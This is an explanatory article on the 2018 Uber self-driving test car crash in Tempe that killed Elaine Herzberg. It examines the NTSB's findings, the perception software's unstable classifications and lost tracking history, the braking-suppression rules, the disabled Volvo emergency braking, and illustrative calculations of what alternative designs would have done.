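# The 2018 Uber self-driving test car fatality in Tempe as an organizational accident

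## What happened in Tempe, and what is in dispute?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The ride-hailing company Uber operated the car through its Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), the division that built and tested its self-driving system. One Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to monitor the road and the system and take over in an emergency. It was the first death in a crash of an autonomous test vehicle, according to *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash*, a story from the Arizona public broadcaster AZPM. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, investigated the crash for twenty months and adopted its conclusions on 19 November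 2019.

### The crash

Herzberg was crossing the northbound side of North Mill Avenue, about 400 feet south of Curry Road. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes two through lanes and a bicycle lane there, with the road widening to add two left-turn lanes, so pedestrians have 51 feet of roadway to cross. A landscaped median about 71 feet wide lies to the west. At the time, red bricks formed an X across the median and looked like a footpath, although four signs there prohibited pedestrians from crossing and directed them to use a crosswalk. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north. Investigators could not establish how Herzberg had reached the median. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on.

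It was 9:58 p.m., and the road was dry and lit by streetlights. NTSB investigators who went back at the same hour a few days later found that visibility was considerably better than the car's video suggests.

The car, a modified 2017 Volvo XC90 SUV, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route through downtown Tempe. It had been on public roads for 39 minutes, and the automated system had been driving continuously for the last 19. It approached in the right-hand lane at 45 mph, the posted limit. Herzberg was walking east, from the car's left to its right, and had already crossed the turn lanes and the left through lane when the front of the car hit her at 39 mph. The car had slowed mainly for a right turn that its route required at Curry Road, rather than in response to her. The operator turned the wheel an instant before the impact and braked just after it. Herzberg died at the scene,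 and the operator was unhurt.

### The company and the car

Uber set up ATG in 2015, with headquarters in Pittsburgh, to develop an automated vehicle. By March 2018 the division had more than 1,000 employees and ran tests in Tempe, Scottsdale, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto. The Tempe center had 40 Volvos of the same model and employed 254 operators under 16 supervisors. The center had given free rides during earlier tests, but Uber ATG stopped carrying passengers in November 2017 to concentrate on development. From then on, the Tempe cars ran tests to collect data for improving the system.

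That system was a developmental automated driving system (ADS). An ADS is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged. Uber ATG's version changed lanes, overtook slow vehicles, made turns, and stopped at traffic lights and stop signs. "Developmental" means that it was unfinished, and that its engineers expected it to make mistakes and ran it partly to find them. Any new product goes through such a stage, but the NTSB points out that an ADS is tested partly on public roads, among people like Herzberg who have no part in the project.

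The system could drive only on routes that Uber ATG had already mapped. Staff first drove a sensor-equipped car manually along each route to record the curbs, lane markings, signals, signs and buildings. On later trips, the software compared sensor data with this map to track the car's position. Uber ATG also limited testing in Tempe to speeds of up to 45 mph and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but it did not restrict testing in the dark. Engineers call these permitted places and conditions the operational design domain.

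The car sensed its surroundings mainly with lidar, radar and cameras. Lidar (light detection and ranging) measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. A single lidar unit on the roof scanned in every direction to a range of more than 100 meters (328 feet). The software used the data to detect objects, classify them as, for example, vehicles or pedestrians, and check the car's position against the map. At 45 mph, a car travels 328 feet in about five seconds.

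Radar works on the same principle with radio waves. Eight radar units around the car alternated between a narrow scan with a range of 180 meters and a wider one with a range of 65 meters, and they also helped detect and classify objects. Eleven cameras helped with this too, and their images allowed the software to recognize traffic signs and see whether a light was red or green. Darkness affects cameras differently from lidar and radar, because cameras depend on available light, while lidar and radar emit the signals they measure. The software combined the data from all three types of sensor into a continuously updated model of the car's surroundings.

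The ADS logged no sensor or system failure during the trip. It detected an object in the road well before the impact, but it never classified the object as a pedestrian or predicted her path in time.

### Driving and helping to drive

The Volvo also had factory-installed driver assistance, which is easy to confuse with the ADS. Driver assistance helps a person who is still the driver. It can hold the car in its lane or keep a set distance from the car in front. It also includes automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver, but only when a collision is imminent. Volvo's AEB was part of a system sold as City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists as well as cars. The AEB was inactive on the night of the crash because Uber ATG's test cars switched off Volvo's driver assistance whenever the ADS was engaged.

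Engineers and regulators usually distinguish driver assistance from an automated driving system (ADS) using a scale from the engineering standards body SAE International, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Up to Level 2, the technology is driver assistance, and a human must watch the road at all times. From Level 3 upward, it is an ADS. A Level 3 system may still need a person to take over, while a Level 4 system is meant to drive without human help within its operational design domain. According to the NTSB, Uber ATG's system was intended to be Level 4.

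The scale describes what a finished system is intended to do, so it fits a test car rather badly. By that measure, the car in Tempe needed no driver on its mapped route, but in practice the main protection in an emergency was a person who had to watch the road as closely as any driver while doing none of the driving. The NTSB noted that with such vehicles it may not be obvious whether the computer, the human, or both are in control. Much of the later argument about the crash stems from this arrangement.

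### What the NTSB does

The NTSB is independent of the agencies that regulate transport. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, but only those highway accidents that "the Board selects", in the words of the federal statute published by GovInfo. For each case it determines a probable cause and may issue safety recommendations, which it cannot compel anyone to follow. The day after the Tempe decision, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt testified to the US Senate that the agency sets no operating standards and certifies no organizations, people or equipment (*Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2019).

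The NTSB also does not decide who is to blame. Its investigations have no opposing parties and do not settle anyone's rights or liabilities, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. "Probable cause" here is a term of safety investigation, unrelated to the standard of the same name that US police must meet before arresting someone. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, staff draft a report, and then either an office director approves it or the Board's members adopt it at a public meeting. The Tempe report went to a public meeting.

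Uber ATG, Volvo and the Arizona Department of Transportation were all parties to the investigation, and Uber ATG supplied most of the technical record. NTSB investigators compared this record with data from Volvo's recorders where the two overlapped, and found the car's movements consistent. The comparison is a good check on speed and braking, but less useful for checking how the software classified Herzberg, for which Uber ATG's logs are the main evidence.

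### The probable cause

The Board's conclusion has three tiers, and since later arguments turn on which item stands in which tier, the structure is worth setting out. In close paraphrase, the NTSB determined the following:

- **Probable cause:** the operator failed to monitor the road and the ADS, because her personal cell phone distracted her visually throughout the trip.
- **Contributing to the crash:** Uber ATG (1) had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, (2) oversaw its operators ineffectively, and (3) lacked adequate mechanisms for dealing with their automation complacency. All three were a consequence of its inadequate safety culture.
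- **Further factors:** (1) Herzberg, who was impaired, crossed outside a crosswalk, and (2) the Arizona Department of Transportation exercised insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

Automation complacency is a person's insufficient monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system rarely fails. Safety culture is the shared values, attitudes and practices that determine how an organization manages safety. Herzberg's blood test showed methamphetamine at a level that the Board took as a strong sign of impairment, but the Board concluded only that the drug had "possibly" contributed to her decision to cross.

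The Board also ruled out several possible factors. The operator had a valid license and knew how the system worked. Investigators found no evidence that she was tired or intoxicated, although nobody took a blood sample. The car had no mechanical defect that could have contributed, and the emergency services responded promptly.

The statement puts the operator's lapse first and the company's failings second, but the Board also found that Uber ATG's safety culture created conditions that contributed "specifically to the vehicle operator's extended distraction". Sumwalt, the chairman, went further when he opened the meeting. According to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), he called the inappropriate actions of both the driving system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", namely the safety culture.

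The probable cause statement also does not mention that the software failed to recognize a pedestrian, or that neither Uber ATG's system nor Volvo's braked hard. It covers them only by implication, under "risk assessment". The Board dealt with both in its separate findings, where it treated them as risks that Uber ATG should have anticipated and managed. The Board chose to describe the crash this way, and someone with a different theory of accidents might have described it differently.

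### The question

The sequence of events is fairly well established, and the dispute is mostly about what kind of accident it was. The answer differs between two theories, neither of which the NTSB's report cites. The psychologist James Reason argued that organizational accidents are caused largely by latent conditions, which are weaknesses left by earlier decisions in design, management or regulation. In his account, these weaknesses do harm only in combination with other factors, such as a mistake by someone at the scene. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are so intricate and fast-moving that several failures will sooner or later interact in a way that designers and operators did not anticipate. He called this a system accident.

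Both descriptions partly fit the Tempe crash. Months earlier, Uber ATG had made decisions that removed protections. The crash also involved perception software, braking rules and a human monitor, which depended on one another in ways that may not have been obvious to the people who put them together. If a competent safety department, knowing what Uber ATG knew before March 2018, would have foreseen how these parts would interact, then better management could probably have saved Herzberg's life, and the remedy is to require such management of every company that tests on public roads. If it would not have, good management might make such crashes rarer, but a system of this kind would go on producing them however well its owners ran it. Regulators would then have to ask whether it should be on public roads at all, as well as how carefully the company tests it.

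## Why did the software not predict that Herzberg would cross its path?

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead, and tracked her until the car hit her. But a car traveling at 45 mph has to slow down or steer based on where a person will be several seconds later. Uber ATG's software therefore had to forecast Herzberg's movement, and it never forecast that she would walk across the road.

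### From detection to motion plan

The software went through five steps for each object around the car, and repeated them as new sensor data came in:

1. The lidar, radar or cameras detected the object. The software estimated its speed and heading and started a tracking history, the record of its earlier positions.
2. It classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. When combining the sensors' data, it favored some tracking methods over others and gave preference to recent observations.
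3. It assigned most objects a goal, which is the typical destination or direction for an object of that class. A vehicle in a traffic lane usually had the goal of continuing along the lane.
4. It used the goal and the tracking history to generate several possible paths.
5. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, it changed the motion plan, meaning the car's intended speed and steering. A change made early could be gentle.

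Goals are useful because past movement can be a poor guide to where an object will go. A car entering a bend will normally follow the bend, even though a straight line through its last few positions would run off the road. But the goal depends on the object's class, so a classification mistake also affects the predicted path and the motion plan.

### The last 5.6 seconds

NTSB investigators reconstructed the sequence from a playback of sensor data that Uber ATG supplied. Their table, condensed here, lists each change in the software's label for Herzberg or its prediction of her path. Each entry applied until the next one.

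| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between stationary and along the left through lane | No |
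| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane | Fully |

The radar detected Herzberg first and estimated her speed. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, at roughly 325 feet, close to the limit of its range. The software treated the lidar detection as a new object with no tracking history or known velocity, and predicted that it would stay where it was.

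At 4.2 seconds before impact, the label changed to vehicle, and the software again started without a tracking history. By 3.9 seconds it had a short history under that label. It combined this with a vehicle's usual goal and predicted that Herzberg would travel north along the left through lane, beside the car. Over the next second or so, the label switched several times between vehicle and other. After each switch the software predicted that she would stay still, and whenever the label held, it predicted that she would continue along the left lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's lane, so the software made no plan to avoid her.

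At 2.6 seconds before impact, the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle, which was partly right because she was pushing one. It again predicted first that she would remain stationary and then that she would travel along the left lane.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the software again classified her as "other". Because it predicted that she would stay still, it planned to steer past her on the right. She was walking from left to right, so this maneuver would have taken the car toward where she was heading. Three-tenths of a second later, the maneuver was no longer possible.

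At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software again classified Herzberg as a bicycle and assigned her the usual goal of continuing along the lane. Because she had now reached the car's lane, this put her predicted path in front of the car. The software detected an emergency and began action suppression, a one-second delay in which it withheld braking. It still had not predicted that she would cross, and it detected the danger only because she was already in the car's lane.

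### How changing labels led to wrong predictions

Wrong and unstable labels are common in automated driving. In *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* (2019), Brad Templeton, a commentator on self-driving cars, points out that lidar shows a distant person with a bicycle as little more than a diffuse blob of dots, and that radar works less well on someone walking across its field of view. Cameras should be better at identifying objects, but the NTSB's table attributes every label to lidar or radar, and its report contains very little about how the software interpreted the camera images. In the forward camera's recording, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. The NTSB's final report gives two different reasons why the software never labeled her a pedestrian. The factual section says it was because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, but the analysis section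 says only that identifying objects is hard for any such system. Templeton thinks the bicycle was probably the reason.

The unstable labels led to a failed prediction partly because the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the label. Herzberg walked in a nearly straight line at a fairly steady pace, which is about the easiest movement to extrapolate. But each new label left the software with a single position, and it takes at least two to work out which way someone is walking. The NTSB gives no reason for this design. Engineers may have worried that a changed label meant the sensors had picked up a different object, in which case the old history would mislead. But changing the label of the same object does not make its past positions less accurate.

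Uber ATG also gave objects labeled "other" no goal, since it is hard to say where an unknown object is typically going. The software treated these objects as stationary and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were already directly in the car's path. The label for the greatest uncertainty therefore led to a very definite and incautious prediction that the object would stay still.

Templeton calls the lost history "the real technical error", but the NTSB's table suggests that it is not quite the whole explanation. The software classified Herzberg as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, which gave it about a second to build up a new history. In that time she walked roughly six feet to the right, from the middle of the left lane to the edge of the car's lane. Yet the table shows no change in the prediction that she would continue along the left lane. The goal that the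 software assigned to the bicycle seems to have outweighed a second of evidence that she was moving sideways. This is only an inference, because the NTSB cautions that path prediction depended on many factors that the table leaves out. If it is right, keeping the history might not have been enough unless Uber ATG had also designed the software to allow for objects that cross the road.

### What a simpler forecast would have shown

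The following illustrative calculation is not part of the NTSB's analysis. It estimates what the software could have predicted if it had kept Herzberg's earlier positions and assumed that she would continue walking at the same speed in the same direction.

The road was 51 feet wide, including a 4-foot bicycle lane and two through lanes of 13.6 feet each. This left 19.8 feet for the turn lanes, which were only beginning to form there. The left through lane therefore started 19.8 feet from the median curb, and the car's lane started 33.4 feet from it.

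The NTSB gives two useful positions. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median curb at 5.6 seconds, and had just entered the left through lane, at about 19.8 feet, at 3.9 seconds. Her walking speed was therefore about:

(19.8 − 10) ÷ (5.6 − 3.9) ≈ 5.8 feet per second

That is about 4 mph, a brisk walk. At 3.9 seconds the car was about 243 feet from the point of impact and traveling at 44.8 mph, or 65.7 feet per second. At that speed it would arrive in 3.7 seconds, by which time Herzberg's distance from the curb would be about:

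19.8 + (5.8 × 3.7) ≈ 41 feet

This is between 7 and 8 feet into the car's lane, a little past the center. The actual impact was 8.14 feet into the lane, according to police measurements cited in Marc Green's review of the crash, *Death By Uber 1*.

A constant-velocity forecast would therefore have predicted the collision 3.9 seconds before impact, while the real software recognized it only 1.2 seconds before. With the earlier forecast, the car could have stopped from 243 feet at an average deceleration of about 0.28 g (28 percent of the acceleration due to gravity), less than half of the 0.71 g that Uber ATG allowed the software to use.

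Herzberg's exact walking speed makes little difference. Green estimates 6.3 feet per second, but this assumes a full-width turn lane at a point where the turn lanes were still forming. Police figures in Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash ‘Avoidable,’ Driver’s Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck* work out to about 4.6 feet per second. At either speed, she would have been in the car's lane when the car arrived.

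Real sensor data are noisier than these figures, and a car that relied only on such forecasts would brake for many people who walk toward its lane and then stop. These problems are a good reason to use goals as well as history, but not to discard the history.

### Could the software recognize pedestrians away from crosswalks?

A common claim about the crash is that Uber's software could recognize pedestrians only near crosswalks. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum made this claim in *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* (2019), and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still quotes an account in which the car "had not been programmed to classify a jaywalker".

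According to the NTSB's analysis, the software could detect and identify pedestrians, but it never classified Herzberg as one, so it never applied its rules for predicting a pedestrian's path to her. Those rules did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing when they were away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict from a pedestrian's observed speed that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

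The confusion comes from the NTSB itself. A sentence in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, says that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that the design did not include "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", a phrase Fortune (2019) quoted. The factual section of the final report repeats the sentence almost unchanged, and so presents a gap in the assignment of goals as if it were the reason for the wrong label. The analysis section, some twenty pages later, separates the two. Templeton had made the same mistake in earlier coverage and corrected it after the Board's hearing.

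Templeton also concludes that the missing goal played no role in the crash, but the NTSB lists it as one of three reasons for the failed prediction, along with the wrong labels and the lost history. Templeton is right about what happened, because a rule about pedestrians cannot affect an object labeled a bicycle. But the missing goal would have mattered if the software had switched to the pedestrian label as late as 2.6 seconds before impact. The software would have discarded the tracking history and had no crossing goal to use instead. A correct label would have helped only if it had come early enough, and lasted long enough, for the software to measure her speed again.

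### A system without faults on a familiar road

The ADS logged none of this as a failure. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* noted that every aspect of the system was operating normally and that there were no diagnostic messages. The ADS could detect problems such as a sensor error or a failure to record data. But its engineers had designed it to discard a tracking history and to treat an unknown object as stationary, so neither counted as a fault.

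Uber ATG's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, so the car was in familiar surroundings. Those trips are weak evidence that the software could handle people crossing the road, because most pedestrians wait for a gap in the traffic, and an operator could take over when a pedestrian did not.

Uber ATG also knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Operators, including the one in the crash, told NTSB investigators that they routinely encountered them while the cars were driving themselves. (In the report's analysis section, "routinely" becomes "occasionally", with no explanation.) Uber ATG even used motorized dummy pedestrians on a closed course to train operators for these encounters, which its software was poorly equipped to predict.

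Evidence about the road itself is more mixed. In June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 bicyclists in 24 hours on a stretch of about 500 feet near the crash site, although a nearby musical event had probably raised the numbers. The stretch had no recorded pedestrian injuries or deaths in the previous ten years. The NTSB still held that anyone testing self-driving cars in a city should anticipate people crossing between intersections. It is harder to say whether Uber ATG could also have anticipated how its rules for labels, histories and goals would interact.

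### Uber ATG's fix and its simulation

After the crash, Uber ATG changed both parts of the prediction process. The software now kept all of an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used them together with the object's possible goals to predict its path. It could also assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk.

When NTSB investigators asked what difference the changes would have made in Tempe, Uber ATG ran the crash's sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the company, the new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 meters (290 feet), 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

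The simulation is good evidence that the sensors had collected enough information, because the new software worked from the same data. It is much weaker evidence about how the software would have handled the next unusual pedestrian. Uber ATG ran the test itself, six months after the crash, knowing exactly what the software had to recognize and when. The September version also contained other changes, so the result does not show which change made the difference. Because the new software labeled Herzberg correctly from an early stage, the simulation hardly tested whether its predictions would stay accurate through a series of wrong labels. Uber ATG also did not try the changes on a comparable road. It resumed public testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

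According to the NTSB's technical report, Uber ATG had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash. The report does not specify whether the new treatment of tracking history was one of them.

### Uncertain objects in later systems

Other driving systems have since had similar problems tracking pedestrians. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who then ended up in the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that the taxi's software began tracking her 38 seconds before the taxi hit her, dropped the track 2 seconds before impact, and then classified and tracked her only intermittently. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated crash involving Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo detected a pedestrian,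 lost her for a few frames of sensor data, and planned a new path without accounting for her. By the time it detected her again, it was too late to stop.

One response is to set stricter standards for the labels. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the Tempe crash to argue for precise, testable requirements, such as classifying an object correctly in at least four out of five frames. Uber ATG's software would have failed such a test badly. But such a requirement covers only the labels, and the car also needs a safe way to respond when a label is wrong.

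*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety research, recommends designing software to notice when an object or situation is unlike those in its training data and then behave more cautiously, for instance by slowing down. It cites Tempe among the cases that justify this combination of out-of-distribution detection and a conservative fallback. Uber ATG's rule for "other" objects did nearly the opposite, since an object that the software could not identify had to be directly in the car's path before it counted as an obstacle.

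The survey describes good practice and does not document what any particular company's cars do today. A car that slows for everything it cannot identify will also sometimes brake unnecessarily. In the Apollo simulations, the car also stopped for an obstacle that did not exist. Uber ATG worried about such false alarms, and this concern shaped its rules for emergency braking.

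## Why did neither braking system stop the car?

Uber ATG's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 43.2 mph and was about 73 feet (22 meters) from Herzberg. Volvo's factory AEB and the ADS could both brake without the operator. However, the AEB was always off while the ADS was driving, and the ADS's rules delayed and limited braking in an emergency.

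Accounts of the crash often merge these two facts into the single claim that "emergency braking was disabled". The confusion goes back to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018. The NTSB wrote that Volvo's functions were off under computer control. In a later passage about Uber's own system, it added that emergency braking maneuvers were "not enabled" in that mode, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Fortune (2018) then gave erratic behavior as the reason Volvo's functions were off, and the broadcaster KQED reported that the car did not slow down because its "built-in emergency braking feature was disabled". Raj Rajkumar, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, came closer. KJZZ (2018) reported that he thought Volvo's system was probably off to prevent interference between the two companies' software.

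### Uber ATG's rule for emergencies

Uber ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so a limit on jerk stops the brakes from coming on suddenly. At 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s².

The NTSB's final report and its technical report describe what happened next:

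1. The software began action suppression and withheld braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. It gave the operator no alert.
2. If the situation was still hazardous, the software worked out whether braking within both limits would prevent the collision.
3. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed.
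4. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard merely to make the impact less severe.

Action suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg and traveling at 40.5 mph. The alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown. Because of a slight communication delay, the data do not show whether the slowdown began before the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

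The company told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the software detects a hazard that does not exist and the car makes an extreme maneuver. A car that brakes hard with nothing in front of it may be hit from behind. According to the NTSB, Uber ATG's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed hard braking by the ADS, so we can conclude only that the worry about rear-end collisions was reasonable.

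The NTSB does not spell this out, but the rule would normally lead to step 4 if the hazard was real and stayed in the car's path. An emergency was by definition a situation in which braking within the limits would not prevent a collision. One second later, a car traveling at 43 mph would be some 60 feet closer, and stopping in time would be even harder. Step 3 could apply only if something had changed during that second, for instance if the person had moved or the software had revised its prediction. The preliminary report's phrase "not enabled" therefore fairly describes what the system would do in most real emergencies, even though the final report describes a conditional rule.

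The two reports also differ in other details. The preliminary report stated that the system detected the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact and that the braking threshold was 6.5 m/s², while the final report gives 1.2 seconds and 7 m/s². The preliminary report also stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator, whereas the final report describes an alarm after action suppression. This last difference had no practical importance in Tempe, since an operator can do little with 0.2 seconds of warning.

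The Board accepted that briefly suppressing a planned maneuver, as the one-second delay did, "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because errors are expected in a developmental system. It objected mainly to combining this delay with a rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, and concluded that the rule increased the risk of testing on public roads.

The distinction seems right because false alarms are a good reason to check before braking, but a weaker reason not to brake afterward. Some false alarms will last longer than a second, but by then the software has more evidence that the hazard is real, and not braking when the car is about to hit someone gives up the last chance to reduce the harm.

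### How much difference would harder braking have made?

The following calculation estimates how fast the car would have been going at impact under different braking rules, starting from the moment the software detected the emergency. It is illustrative and not part of the NTSB's analysis.

The starting speed was 43.2 mph, or 19.31 m/s. The recorded speeds over the next 1.2 seconds give a remaining distance of 22.26 meters. Tempe police determined that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or 9.02 m/s², on that road. At that rate it would have stopped in:

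19.31² ÷ (2 × 9.02) ≈ 20.7 meters

With an immediate deceleration of 7 m/s², the speed at the point of impact would have been:

√(19.31² − 2 × 7 × 22.26) ≈ 7.83 m/s, or about 18 mph

A jerk limit *j* makes the deceleration build up gradually. After *t* seconds of braking, the car is moving *jt*²/2 slower and is *jt*³/6 short of where it would have been without braking. These formulas hold until the deceleration reaches 7 m/s², where it stays.

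| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 g, immediately | 21 m | Stops about 1.6 m short |
| 7 m/s², immediately | 27 m | 18 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 30 m | 23 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 40 m | 35 mph |
| What happened | – | 39 mph |

The calculation assumes that the brakes respond instantly and that the car does not steer. Real brakes take time to build pressure, and a delay of only 0.2 seconds would turn the full stop in the first row into an impact at about 14 mph. The calculation also ignores that the car was already slowing at roughly 1 m/s² for the right turn. If the braking had built up from there, the two jerk-limited impacts would have been at about 22 and 31 mph. Herzberg was also still walking, and immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have given her about 0.4 seconds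 more, enough to move another two or three feet.

The limit on jerk, the rate at which deceleration could increase, mattered more in this crash than the 0.71 g limit on deceleration, which is the focus of the NTSB's discussion of the braking rule. The software had 1.2 seconds left and needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, so the car would have hit Herzberg before its braking reached the deceleration limit. The jerk limit alone was enough to produce an impact at about 35 mph.

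Action suppression alone was about as damaging. If the software had waited one second and then braked at the full 0.92 g, the car would still have hit her at about 36 mph.

Relaxing any one rule would therefore have done little. Without action suppression, the software would have gone straight to step 4, with an alarm and a gradual slowdown, because the permitted braking could not prevent the collision. If the software had been allowed to brake for mitigation but suppression had stayed in place, it would have had a fifth of a second to brake, and the braking would barely have begun before impact. Reducing the impact speed to about 23 mph would have required at least three changes: no suppression, braking for mitigation and a higher jerk limit. A car at 23 mph has a little over a third of the kinetic energy it has at 39 mph, so the lower speed could have made a difference to Herzberg, but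 the car would still have hit her.

On paper, the last moment to begin braking for a full stop was just after the software detected the emergency, because a car that brakes steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered at its original speed in the same time. The NTSB put that moment earlier, at about 2 seconds before impact, when it considered what an attentive operator could have done. It seems to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds that stopping requires from the time available, without accounting for the shorter distance the car covers while braking.

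The car could have avoided the crash much more gently by slowing down earlier. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made this argument in August 2018, according to *Fatal Uber self-driving crash would have been avoided had Volvo XC90's safety* (2018). If Uber had programmed the car to brake when its sensors first detected something in the road, there would have been more time for the software to identify Herzberg and for her to finish crossing.

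When the car hit the pedestrian, she needed only about one more second, at her estimated walking speed, to leave its lane. The car covered the last 350 feet at an average of about 43 mph, and an average of 36 mph would have given her that second. But a car programmed to slow down like this would also slow down for a great many objects that never enter its lane.

### Why Uber ATG switched off Volvo's system

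Volvo's AEB did not depend on Uber ATG's labels, predictions or braking limits, so it could have served as a backup when they failed. Volvo gave Uber ATG the access it needed to switch AEB off automatically. Other Volvo safety equipment, such as the airbags and seat belt pretensioners, stayed active.

Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible, for two reasons. Volvo's radars and the ones Uber ATG had added used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the car's brake module to receive commands from two sources, so the module had no rule for which command to follow if both the AEB and the ADS tried to brake.

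These are real engineering problems. A radar that picks up another radar's signals may report an object that is not there, and an AEB that brakes in the middle of a maneuver planned by the ADS could cause a crash. The Board accepted that Uber ATG was responding to "technical complexities", but criticized the company for removing Volvo's protection without fully replacing it. The ADS had longer-range sensors and far more computing power, but it braked less hard than Volvo's system could, and only when braking would prevent a crash altogether. The NTSB judged that some of the ADS's collision avoidance abilities were below those of the system it replaced.

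### Would Volvo's system have prevented the crash?

Claims Journal (2018) reported that David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, thought it would have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In an interview quoted there, he said more cautiously that Herzberg might not have died.

Volvo simulated for the NTSB how its own braking system would have responded. Its engineers used the car's known position and speed and created 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the video from the car. In each, she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulated system detected that she was on a collision path at 50 meters (164 feet), when she was fully within the radar's range and the camera's view. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds.

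If the driver did nothing, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations, because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

It is physically plausible that braking 1.4 seconds before impact would have stopped the car in time. The car was then about 26 meters from the point of impact and needed about 21 meters to stop at full braking, which left several meters for the brakes to respond. Uber ATG's software detected the emergency only 0.2 seconds later.

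The simulation's main weakness is that it assumed ideal sensor operation. The crash happened at night, and Volvo's system relied partly on a camera. If that camera had detected Herzberg no earlier than she appears in Uber ATG's recordings, the warning at 2.5 seconds would have come later, although braking at 1.4 seconds might still have been possible. Volvo also had an interest in showing that its product worked.

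Another complication is that the car was traveling at about the highest speed at which City Safety could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. According to the NTSB, that limit was 43 mph, and 1.4 seconds before impact the car was going between 43.2 and 43.8 mph. The limit may have been rounded from 70 km/h, which is 43.5 mph, but the car would still have been right at it. The NTSB also gives the system's greatest speed reduction as 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. From nearly 44 mph, this would leave an impact speed of about 14 to 16 mph, but the simulation's result was less than 10. The NTSB does not explain the gap, though the car's slowing for the turn may account for part of it.

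Physical tests are more convincing about the sensors because they used real ones and so did not depend on the simulation's main assumption. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research center, recreated the crash on a closed course, driving a standard 2017 XC90 at the same speed toward a motorized dummy that pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a significantly reduced speed.

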